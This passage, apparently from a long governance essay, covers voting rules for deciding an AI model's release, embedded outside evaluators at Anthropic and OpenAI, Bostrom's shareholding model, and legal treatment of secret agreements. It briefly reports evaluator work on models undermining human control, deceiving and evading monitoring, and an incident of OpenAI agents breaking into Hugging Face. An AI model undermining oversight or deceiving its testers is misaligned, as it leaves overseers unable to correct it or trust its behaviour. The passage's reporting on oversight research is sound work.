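- If the top two options go to a run-off, the sceptics switch to their second choice and the developer sells to everyone, by 60 to 40.
- If members first vote between selling to everyone and vetted defenders, then compare the winner with keeping the model private, it stays private, by 65 to 35.

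An organiser who knew the members' preferences could therefore get any of the three results and truthfully say that the assembly had voted for it. It helps to announce the rule before anyone knows those preferences, and to let someone other than the developer choose it.

Discussion can remove the cycle without anyone changing their first choice. If the sceptics came to see vetted access as a compromise between the extremes and ranked it second, vetted access would beat keeping the model private by 75 to 25 and selling it to everyone by 65 to 35. But discussion won't always have this effect, and the sceptics' original ranking is reasonable.

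Under the run-off rule, voters can also get a result they prefer by not voting. If 16 hospital workers stay at home, only 24 members put vetted defenders first, so that option is eliminated. The remaining hospital workers then support keeping the model private, which wins by 49 to 35. If the 16 had voted, the result would have been selling the model to everyone, which they like less.

Evidence from cities suggests that changing the voting rule can help. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) reports, from work in Aarau, Switzerland, and in Polish cities, that fairer voting methods produced more winners and better representation. But a city can pick several projects at once, while the assembly has to choose one way of releasing the model.

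### Testing whether an AI system responds to people

Bachmann and colleagues apply the same mathematics to an AI system's answers. They write the system as a function, f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is the user's request, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n groups, and Y is the answer. For any given request, the system resembles a voting rule, with the groups as voters and the possible answers as candidates.

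In one example, a chatbot helps school pupils choose a degree. Education officials want it to cover public and private institutions, parents want information about scholarships, and eight institutions each want a prominent mention. When a pupil who likes playing and thinking about video games asks what to study, the chatbot has to balance these wishes in its reply.

Researchers can then check the system against conditions from voting theory. The participation condition requires that no group does worse by stating its preferences, which rules out the hospital workers' problem in the run-off. Pareto efficiency rules out an answer if another available answer is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Anonymity requires equal treatment of all groups, which is not enough on its own because a system that ignores everyone also meets that condition.

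Because AI systems are complicated and partly random, Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting how often a system violates the conditions rather than requiring it to meet them every time. To test participation, a researcher would remove one group's preferences at a time and check whether that group prefers the answer produced without them. If the group did in 80 out of 1,000 trials, the system would have failed 8% of the time. A quick check for the other conditions compares an answer that uses the groups' preferences with one that ignores them. If everyone prefers the second answer, the consultation has made things worse.

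One of the proposed conditions can be impossible to meet. Bachmann and colleagues adapt majority rule to require that a system not choose an answer if a majority prefers another available one. In the assembly's cycle, this excludes all three options, so a developer using the condition would need a further rule for cycles.

They also consider fairness over time. A small university may have no relevant course when one pupil asks for advice, but if the chatbot never mentions the university to pupils who would suit its courses, the system is treating it unfairly. A test of single answers could easily miss this.

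Bachmann and colleagues suggest that people vote on which measures matter in deciding whether to authorise a system, and on minimum standards for those measures. They would use medians to limit the effect of extreme votes. Suppose five groups say what share of hospitals must have repaired their systems before the flaw-finding model is released, and their answers are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The median and the average are both 70%. If the group most eager for release changes its answer from 50% to 0%, the average falls to 60%, but the median stays at 70%.

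Bachmann and colleagues did not test these conceptual proposals on a live system. In practice, another AI model might have to infer which of two answers a group would prefer, and its mistakes would distort the test. The developer is also not one of the voters, because it designs the function. A developer could keep ignoring people even after the mathematics showed that it was doing so.

### Evaluators inside companies

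Assembly members can't safely see everything a developer knows, so someone with more access has to look on the public's behalf. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his description of their job, which is to check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

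Outside evaluators traditionally tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm while the company is still testing it or using it internally. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any release. The danger also depends on things that testing the model alone can't reveal, such as whether the company monitors all its systems and what staff do after a warning.

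#### What Anthropic has allowed

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators would see the evidence and publish their conclusions. This is a form of graded disclosure, though with a private nonprofit in place of a public authority.

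Anthropic has given six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

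Reuters says that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says Anthropic may redact METR's publications in those areas. The difference matters because if METR can see the material, it can at least judge whether the missing details would change its conclusions.

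Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three levels of access. At the first, evaluators study a narrow question and need permission to publish. At the second, they receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge. METR is at the third, with similar publication rights and access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

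These terms came out of a negotiation. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The final terms with METR are much better for the public than a simple veto would have been.

#### What OpenAI has allowed

In September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of their pilots, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work of all four assessors.

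| Assessor | Work at OpenAI | Stated length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, with six people |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | Not stated |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks |
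| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not stated |

Apollo's assignment shows why the access matters. Its team will ask whether training rewards a model for undermining human control, whether demanding tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. Outsiders with only the finished model could attempt the tests, but they would have little evidence about what training rewards or what has happened in internal use.

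Apollo may publish two reports and explain what it couldn't assess. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

The rules for conversations with staff are stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo over lunch that a manager ignored a warning, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but probably not what it was.

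If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This gives an employee with bad news about a manager a reason not to make contact. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

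OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is reasonable for a pilot, but Altman had promised "employee-like access", and few employees work under such conditions. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired from its safety staff, called the September promise an overpromise that the company was quietly abandoning. He may have a grievance, but he knows the subject well because he was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

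Mowshowitz welcomes the work and thinks the four assessors are good choices, but agrees that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. He points out that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its White House Accord commitments, which it plausibly does, and didn't mention the stronger September pledge. Both the pledge and the new terms are public, so anyone who relied on the pledge can compare them.

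#### Who chooses the evaluators

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will nonetheless pay Accenture directly for its work, though the two already run a joint business group. Accenture, a consulting firm, is too large to depend on one client, but it still has a reason to keep Anthropic happy. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, which would remove one source of pressure.

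It is also unclear how independent Goodfire is from OpenAI. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. But he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence.

Gyges thinks that even METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and METR's right to publish without approval answers part of the criticism. It is harder for a private agreement to give METR the kind of permanent authority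 that bank supervisors have, since a bank can't remove them after an unfavourable report.

Even an evaluator with complete freedom inside a company could miss something serious, because the science of evaluation is also limited. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether results apply outside the settings in which researchers test a model. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the problem grows when researchers test groups of agents rather than single models.

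Developers inform embedded evaluators and hear their views, and the evaluators' reports can inform everyone else, but the evaluators can't block a release. They also might not discover a secret side deal. OpenAI's four assignments concern models, tests and monitoring, so none of the assessors would have an obvious reason to read the hypothetical bank's contract for six months of sole access. Assigning them to check all of a developer's public commitments, including those about customers, would make them more likely to find it.

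### Buying a share

Outsiders can get a say by buying shares, without an invitation from the developer. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI while people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom's main reasons are that property law already exists and has been tested, and that rich and powerful people in many countries would have a personal interest in protecting the arrangement. Rival countries might also race less hard if they owned part of the leading company.

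In his illustration, all shares earn profits, but some carry more votes than others. Class A shares have one vote each, Class B ten and Class C 1,000. Anyone might be able to buy Class A shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI could buy the others. Founders and other key parties could receive Class C shares. There might also be a high cap, such as 20%, on how much of the company a country and its citizens could own together.

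Wide ownership may do little to spread control. For example, if 1% of the shares were Class C and the other 99% were Class A, the Class C holders would have about 91% of the votes. Anthropic's listing made it easier to invest in a frontier developer, but its founders can still outvote all the other shareholders on most matters.

#### Whether money should buy votes

The most serious objection is that this system gives richer people more say. If the Kenyan hospital invested $10,000 in a company worth $1 trillion, it would own one part in 100 million, even if every share carried one vote. A wealthy fund could buy a million times as much influence without having any patients at risk. The fund might also gain from an early release that led to attacks on the hospital.

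Bostrom agrees that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, but asks what the realistic alternative is. A project run by the American government would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them, and decide democratically how to vote the shares.

He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. If a fraction p of the world's people share control equally and the rest have none, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people, so an American project would have a coefficient of about 0.96 even if every American had an equal say.

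That makes open investment slightly more equal than a purely American project. But a coalition of democracies that represented 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, and gave them equal influence would score 0.90, about the same as share ownership. The figure for share ownership also measures money rather than votes, so control could be much less equal if some shares carried extra votes. And many people own shares through funds whose managers vote for them. Bostrom notes that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies, though he compares this to citizens delegating power to elected officials.

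Another objection is that open investment would protect the fortunes of founders and early investors, some of whom may have made AI more dangerous by speeding up the race. Governments could tax very large gains without seizing the company, and Bostrom expects tax revenue to spread some of the profits, but taxes would not give outsiders control over the company.

Outsiders would have more power under one of Bostrom's optional safeguards, which doesn't depend on shares. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send approval messages to the company's data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six countries could shut the data centres down by withholding theirs. Bostrom intends this mainly to stop the host government from seizing the company or cheating foreign investors. If Kenya were one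 of the nine, it could help shut down the data centres if five other countries agreed, but it couldn't use its key to change the terms on which the company released a model.

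## When a secret agreement is legally binding

A secret agreement normally binds the parties who made it unless some further rule applies, because a contract requires an exchange of promises but usually doesn't have to be disclosed to anyone else. Suppose the bank in the equal-access example has paid for its six months of sole access, and the developer then decides to keep its public promise and sell to every bank at once. If the paying bank sues, the developer usually can't use the contract's secrecy as a defense.

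The secret contract stays in force even though the other banks trusted the public promise and may have claims of their own, for instance that the developer misled them. They may also have no claim, because an announcement on a website is often just a policy that the company can change. In that case, only the secret promise is legally binding. If both promises are binding, the developer will have to pay damages for whichever one it breaks.

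In French law, a hidden contract that alters an apparent one is called a *contre-lettre*. It binds the parties, but they can't use it against outsiders, who may still rely on it themselves. American law has no single rule like this, so the effect of a secret agreement depends on several rules.

### Rules that might release the developer

The bank has to show that whoever signed the contract could commit the developer. A chief executive normally can. A sales manager may have no actual authority to grant exclusive rights, but her signature still binds the developer if the developer gave the bank good reason to think she had that authority, for example by letting her sign similar contracts. Secrecy can weaken the bank's case. If she asked the bank to hide the contract from her own legal department, the bank should have doubted her authority. Many European countries keep public registers of who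 may sign for a company, which makes such doubts easier to settle.

Commercial contracts often include a clause stating that the written document is the whole agreement. If the bank signed an ordinary licence with that clause, it would struggle to enforce an executive's earlier spoken promise of sole access. A side letter signed a week later could still be binding, because the parties can change their contract. Courts in many civil-law countries, such as France and Germany, are more willing than American courts to consider what the parties said while negotiating.

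The same clause can hurt the other banks. If their licences don't mention equal access, the developer can argue that the announcement on its website was never part of their agreements. The banks might reply that the announcement fraudulently induced them to sign, but fraud is harder to prove than breach of contract.

Courts also refuse to enforce agreements that are illegal or contrary to public policy, such as a contract to bribe an inspector. According to the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American law that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), courts generally won't order repayment either, even if one party keeps a benefit. If the bank had paid $20 million in advance under an illegal contract, the developer might keep the money and owe nothing.

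Sole access for six months is probably legal, since companies often sell exclusive rights. Competition law might forbid it if other banks couldn't compete without the model. The dishonest part is leaving the announcement on the website. If the contract required the developer to do that in order to mislead the other banks, a court might strike out that clause, or refuse to enforce the whole contract if deception was its main purpose.

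Directors owe their company loyalty and reasonable care. If the developer's directors approved the contract carelessly, shareholders could sue them on the company's behalf, but a bank that had dealt honestly would usually keep its contract. A conflict of interest is more serious. If the bank's chief executive also sat on the developer's board, a court might cancel the deal unless it was fair to the developer, or the other directors or the shareholders had approved it knowing about her position. Such a conflict is plausible, since two of OpenAI's directors run companies that are significant customers. But these duties mainly protect the company and its shareholders. If the bank paid the developer well to break its promises to everyone else, the shareholders might have no grounds for complaint.

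A company's charter is also a weaker obstacle than it sounds. Courts used to treat contracts outside a company's chartered powers as void, which hurt outsiders who had never read the charter. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, and England have mostly abandoned that rule. Shareholders or the state's attorney general can still ask a Delaware court to stop such a contract if they learn of it, so the bank could lose its exclusive period if the developer's charter required equal access.

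An undertaking to a regulator also doesn't automatically cancel a private contract that conflicts with it. If the developer had promised a regulator that it would provide equal access, the regulator might get a court order against the exclusive sale. The bank might then claim damages from the developer, especially if it hadn't known about the undertaking.

The threat of damages can weaken an undertaking even if the developer never breaches it. Suppose a developer has agreed with the attorneys general, as OpenAI has, that a safety committee may halt any release, and then secretly guarantees the bank delivery by 1 March. If the committee stops the release in February, the developer must obey, but the bank can claim compensation unless the contract makes an exception for safety. The committee keeps its veto, but using it can now cost the company money. Because the guarantee is secret, the committee's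 members might not know why management is so keen to release on time.

### Unrecorded deals with banks

American banking law treats hidden agreements much more harshly. When an insured bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, protects the bank's depositors and tries to recover money from its assets, including the loans it made. A loan is worth much less than it appears if the borrower has a private letter excusing him from repaying it.

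D'Oench, Duhme & Co., a securities firm in St. Louis, had letters of that kind. It had sold a bank in Belleville, Illinois, some bonds that later defaulted. In 1926 the firm signed notes (written promises to pay) so that the bank could list them among its assets instead of the bad bonds. The firm's receipts recorded an understanding that the bank would never ask for payment. To keep the notes looking genuine, the firm made some interest payments, which the bank was to return.

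The firm renewed its promise in 1933 with a note for $5,000. The FDIC began insuring the bank in 1934 and acquired the note in 1938 as part of the security for a loan of more than $1 million. It learned of the receipts only after it demanded payment.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *D'Oench, Duhme & Co., Inc. v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (1942) that the firm had to pay the note. Anyone who gives a bank such a note must expect it to mislead the bank's examiners. It was enough that the arrangement was likely to mislead the banking authority, and the FDIC didn't have to show that the firm meant to deceive the FDIC in particular or that the FDIC had lost money as a result. The FDIC didn't exist when the firm signed the note in 1933, but the firm had let the bank go on treating the note as real.

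Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed that the firm should pay, but would have decided the case under state law. He pointed out that the bank had written off the note in 1935, in books that the FDIC examined every year, and that nothing connected a $5,000 note to the bank's solvency. He was probably right that this note did little harm, but if the FDIC had to prove the harm from each hidden agreement, its examiners could never safely rely on a bank's records.

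Congress added a stricter rule in 1950. Under section 1823(e) of the banking code, an agreement that reduces the FDIC's interest in an asset is valid against the FDIC only if it meets four conditions:

- It is in writing.
- The bank and the person claiming under it signed it when the bank acquired the asset.
- The bank's board or loan committee approved it and recorded the approval in its minutes.
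- The bank has kept it in its official records ever since.

*Langley v. FDIC* (1987) shows how strict this is. The Langleys borrowed $450,000 to buy land in Louisiana. They claimed that the bank had lied to them by saying the property covered 1,628.4 acres instead of 1,522, and included 400 acres of mineral rights instead of 75. The FDIC learned of these claims when it examined the bank in April 1984, a month before the bank closed. Nobody had recorded the bank's assurances about the land, so the Langleys couldn't use them as a defence, even if the bank had defrauded them.

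The U.S. Supreme Court gave three reasons for requiring records. Examiners need them to value a failing bank's loans very quickly, usually overnight. Requiring the board to approve unusual terms ensures that it considers them. Requiring signatures at the time of the loan prevents a borrower and a friendly bank employee from inventing better terms once the bank is in trouble. A test based on what the FDIC knew would serve these purposes poorly, so the Court made the result depend on the records alone. An agreement that meets the four conditions therefore binds the FDIC even if the FDIC did not know about it.

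The rule is predictable, but it can punish the victim of a lie rather than the liar. In 1989 Congress extended it to cover claims against the FDIC as well as defences, which exposed more people to that risk. The FDIC (1997) therefore adopted guidelines on when to use its own powers. In one example, a landscaper plants trees around a bank's car park, and the bank fails before paying him. The trees are evidence of his work, but the bank's files contain no contract. Local FDIC staff must get approval from Washington before they use the missing paperwork against him. They need the same approval to use missing paperwork against a borrower whose cancelled cheques prove that he repaid his loan.

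According to the U.S. Department of Justice, plaintiffs sued over an alleged secret promise, much like the one in the equal-access example, by First Republic, a bank that became insolvent in 1988, to make future loans. The district court dismissed their claims under the judge-made *D'Oench* doctrine. People later disagreed about whether Congress had displaced that doctrine. The department's *Brief for the United States and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* addresses that question. Under its 1997 policy, the FDIC relies only on the statutes for agreements made since August 1989.

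### Unregistered treaties

After the First World War, the founders of the League of Nations tried to end the legal force of secret agreements between governments. Article 18 of the League's Covenant required members to register every new treaty or "international engagement" with its secretariat, which would publish it. No treaty was to be binding until it was registered. *Registration of Treaties of the United States* identifies two aims of this requirement: to make reliable texts available and to establish the principle that secret engagements aren't binding. *Legal Effect of Unregistered Treaties in Practice, Under Article 18* treats the sanction for failing to register as an important innovation.

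In 1927 the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told a member of Parliament that he knew of no treaty between League members since 1919 that had gone unregistered (UK Parliament, *League of Nations Treaties Registered*). This is weak evidence that Article 18 worked, because he wouldn't have known about a well-kept secret treaty between two other governments.

Article 18, read literally, also allowed a government that regretted a treaty to argue that it had never been bound, because nobody had registered the text. Lawyers disagreed about what counted as a treaty or an engagement, too. The United Nations Charter kept registration but was drafted to avoid these difficulties. Under Article 102, a party to an unregistered treaty can't invoke it before a UN body, including the International Court of Justice. The treaty still binds the governments that made it, so they can carry it out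 in private or take a dispute to another tribunal.

The question of what counts as a treaty arose again in a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain over islands and their maritime boundary. In December 1990 their foreign ministers and Saudi Arabia's signed the minutes of a meeting about how to settle it. Under the minutes, the case could go to the International Court of Justice if Saudi mediation hadn't succeeded by May 1991. Qatar brought the case that July. Bahrain objected that the minutes were only a record of negotiations. Its foreign minister said that he had never meant to make a binding agreement, and that under Bahrain's constitution a treaty about its territory needed a law before it could take effect.

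In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice ruled that the minutes of a meeting between the two governments were an international agreement because they listed commitments both had accepted, rather than just summarising what each had said. The Court looked at the terms of the minutes and the circumstances in which they were drawn up, and found it unnecessary to consider what Bahrain's foreign minister had privately intended.

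American contract law also judges agreements mainly by what people say and do, so a developer can't rely on an informal title to keep a side deal from being binding. If an executive and the bank signed "notes of a call" in which the developer promised six months of sole access for a stated price, those notes might well be a contract. Developers could therefore easily avoid a disclosure rule that covered only documents called contracts.

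### Secret contracts with governments

To protect secrets, American courts also refuse to hear claims on some secret agreements. In July 1861 William Lloyd agreed with President Lincoln to spy behind Confederate lines for $200 a month. He stayed there throughout the Civil War, but the government repaid only his expenses and not his salary, which would have come to about $9,000.

Lloyd's estate sued and lost. In *Totten, Administrator, v. United States* (1876), the U.S. Supreme Court had no doubt that Lincoln could make such a contract or that the government could lawfully pay Lloyd from a special fund. But it rejected the lawsuit because both sides must have understood that they could never speak about the arrangement, so suing over it was itself a breach. A spy who wanted more money would have to ask the officials who controlled the fund.

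The Court applied the same rule in *Tenet v. Doe* (2005). A husband and wife claimed that the CIA had promised to support them for life if he stayed in his post as a foreign diplomat and spied for the United States. After they moved to the United States, he found a job and agreed to give up his allowance while he was working. He lost the job in 1997, and the CIA refused to resume the payments. The couple argued that this denied them due process, the fair procedure that the Constitution guarantees, but the Court held that they couldn't avoid *Totten* by suing on a different legal theory. It didn't consider closed hearings safe enough, and it worried that former spies could threaten to sue to extract a settlement from an agency that feared exposure.

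*General Dynamics* extended the reasoning from spying to a public contract with secret details. In 1988 the Navy hired two companies to develop the A-12, a stealth aircraft, for $4.8 billion. After they fell almost two years behind, the Navy ended the contract in 1991 and demanded about $1.35 billion back. The companies replied that the government had withheld what it already knew about stealth technology. They couldn't prove this without revealing military secrets, and such secrets had already leaked twice during the case.

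The U.S. Supreme Court decided that if the companies couldn't present their defence, the Navy couldn't pursue its claim. It left the money where it was when the lawsuit began. The companies had spent $3.88 billion and received $2.68 billion, so they didn't have to repay the Navy but didn't recover the remaining $1.2 billion. The Court thought that parties to such a contract must have accepted the risk that secrets would prevent a trial. It added that if only one of several issues in a case is secret, a court can still decide the others.

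A developer could easily end up in this position. Suppose an intelligence agency secretly pays it to leave certain software flaws unfixed for a year. If the agency stops paying, a court may refuse to hear the developer's case. If the developer fixes the flaws early, the agency may be unable to recover its money. Some government AI contracts are still enforceable. The courts heard Anthropic's challenges to the Pentagon's supply chain label, for example, because the relationship was public and they could decide the issues without exposing a secret agreement.

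*Totten* does little to discourage hidden agreements with governments, because an agency that wants to recruit more spies has a reason to pay its current ones even if they cannot sue. The rule also tells the public nothing about these agreements, whereas the banking rule at least lets an examiner find them.

### A recording rule for AI developers

Legislators could adapt section 1823(e) to AI. For example, a law might make any agreement that changes a frontier developer's public commitments unenforceable unless the parties put it in writing, the board approved it at the time, and the developer filed it with a regulator. The bank would then have a strong reason to insist on filing, because otherwise it could pay for six months of sole access and be unable to enforce the deal.

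The hardest part is deciding who may use the rule. Section 1823(e) protects the FDIC, which takes over a failed bank's assets and didn't write the hidden terms. If an AI law instead made unfiled agreements void for everyone, as Article 18 did for treaties, it would reward a developer that made a misleading promise. The developer could take the bank's money, leave the contract unfiled, and then claim that it owed nothing.

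A better version would let the regulator and the customers who relied on the public promise disregard the unfiled contract, but wouldn't let the developer escape the contract by failing to file it. The bank should also be able to file the contract itself, and to get its money back if it tried in good faith to comply. A bank that helped hide the contract might deserve to lose that money.

Such a law would also need a clear baseline to compare contracts against. A bank examiner can compare a note for $5,000 with a letter cancelling it. AI developers' commitments are often much vaguer. If a developer promises only that it "may" consult outside experts, it is hard to tell whether a contract changes that promise. Cautious companies might also file thousands of harmless contracts, and a regulator could miss the important one. The law could reduce this problem by listing the terms that parties must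 file, such as exclusive access, guaranteed release dates and limits on outside testing. It could also exempt small suppliers, such as landscapers, so that they can still collect valid bills.

Filing agreements is useful only if someone reads them. Section 1823(e) works partly because examiners regularly inspect banks and can end a bank's deposit insurance if they find problems. No American regulator routinely examines AI developers' contracts. The new law would need an office for this, perhaps with graded disclosure. A duty to report agreements, with penalties for concealment, would reach companies that don't care whether a court will enforce their deal.

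The parties could also try to avoid American courts by sending disputes to a private arbitrator or choosing foreign law. The statute would have to bar courts from enforcing arbitration awards based on unfiled agreements. Even then, a foreign court might help the bank seize the developer's assets abroad. The statute would change little for secret espionage contracts, because American courts already refuse to hear disputes over them.

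### Deals that need no court

A recording rule affects people who might want to sue. Many business partners never expect to, because each will need something from the other again and so has a reason to keep its promises even without the threat of a lawsuit. Suppose the developer earns $10 million a year from the bank, and values money a year from now at 10% less than money today. If the relationship might continue indefinitely, its future profits are worth about $100 million (10 ÷ 0.10). The developer would then lose by breaking its promise and selling early to the other banks for a one-off gain of $30 million, if doing so ended the relationship. If only one more year of business remained, the developer would be risking about $9 million and would probably break the promise.

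Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agreements between great powers, which have no court above them. In its example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage from advanced AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, this gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1), so both would much prefer a deal that gave them 5,000 each.

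The difficulty comes later, when one country realises that it is winning. It can then take everything, and it may not care much about damage to its reputation. Forethought suggests that the countries could grow in step and punish small breaches before either gained a decisive lead. This works only if each country can see what the other is doing, cares about the future, and cannot win with a single breach. Forethought doubts that these conditions would hold, because a country might develop the crucial technology in secret.

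Dependence on computing power could enforce a secret deal between companies in much the same way. A cloud provider might privately ask a developer not to sell the flaw-finding model to the provider's competitors. Neither side would need to write this down. If the developer sold the model anyway, the provider might deliver its next chips three months late and plausibly blame supply problems. A developer with several cloud providers would have less to fear, but moving a large training run takes time, and the developer's competitors would keep working in the meantime.

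Reputation is a less reliable way to enforce an agreement when the agreement is secret. The bank can hardly warn other customers that the developer broke a promise without admitting that it bought special treatment. The threat of exposure may still deter both of them from breaking the agreement, since either could embarrass the other by leaking the contract. This threat works best when both have about the same amount to lose.

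Forethought also discusses how AI could enforce agreements. Two parties could hand decisions to AI systems designed to carry out the terms even if one party later changed its mind, or they could build an independent enforcer together. In the equal-access example, software might keep every other bank locked out for six months, whatever the developer's managers later wanted. The bank would have to trust that software, and Forethought notes that checking whether another party's system does what its owner claims could be difficult. A secret loyalty would also keep working without further payment or conversation.

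Such methods may matter most for promises about wealth that doesn't exist yet. For example, a developer's founder might secretly offer an official 1% of whatever he earns from AGI in return for a favourable decision. A court wouldn't enforce a bribe, but Forethought points out that even honest promises of this kind are hard to enforce. In most common-law countries, people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't yet exist, and nobody can put money in escrow before it has been earned. The official would have to rely on the founder continuing to need her help, which he might not once he became rich.

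A recording rule would still help a developer that wanted to get out of a secret deal. The cloud provider in the earlier example couldn't sue over the unfiled promise. If the provider retaliated by withholding computers it owed under a written contract, the developer could sue. But the developer would need enough money and spare computing power to survive until the court ruled.

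## Why parties hide agreements, and when hiding fails

Secrecy makes an agreement harder to enforce, but parties accept that when they expect to lose more from publication. Only some of what they stand to lose deserves protection.

### Reasons for secrecy

Security is the easiest reason to defend. If a developer agrees to give a hospital early access to the flaw-finding model, the contract may list flaws that the hospital hasn't repaired, and publishing the list would help criminals. Security justifies hiding the list only until the hospital has repaired the flaws, and it doesn't justify hiding the price.

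Protecting trade secrets is another good reason to keep an agreement confidential. A contract with a chipmaker might describe how the developer trains its models, and a competitor who read it could copy the method without paying for the research. This justifies hiding technical details and perhaps prices, but not a promise to postpone a safety test, because a competitor would learn nothing about building models from it.

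Negotiators need some privacy as well. A developer that wants cheaper computing from a second cloud provider won't want that provider to know what the first one charges. People also make offers they may later withdraw. If a union told a developer in private that it might accept 500 job losses in return for better pay, and its members read this in a newspaper the next day, the talks would probably end. This argument for privacy is much stronger for drafts than for the final terms, which other people have to live under.

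Avoiding blame is a worse reason for secrecy. Suppose a developer has promised outside testing, then agrees with a customer to skip it to meet a deadline. Publishing that agreement would hurt the developer only because its customers and regulators would have good grounds to object. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, warn that AI companies may have incentives to prevent research into risks, or to conceal or distort its findings. They draw on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries, which makes the motive plausible but doesn't show how often AI developers act on it.

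Parties may also hide an agreement in order to evade a rule, as D'Oench, Duhme did when it kept its receipts out of a bank's records so that worthless notes would look like assets. Such an agreement works only if examiners don't see it.

Parties can have several of these reasons for hiding a single contract, and they will cite the most respectable. It helps to ask which clauses each reason applies to and when it stops applying.

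### The missiles in Turkey

In October 1962 the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the United States was preparing to bomb or invade the island. On Saturday 27 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey in exchange. President Kennedy replied with a letter offering only a promise not to invade Cuba. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would also remove the Jupiters if Moscow kept this secret. Khrushchev announced the next day that he was withdrawing his missiles.

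This was the governmental equivalent of a secret side deal. Officially, the United States conceded only a promise not to invade, and Congress and America's allies relied on that account.

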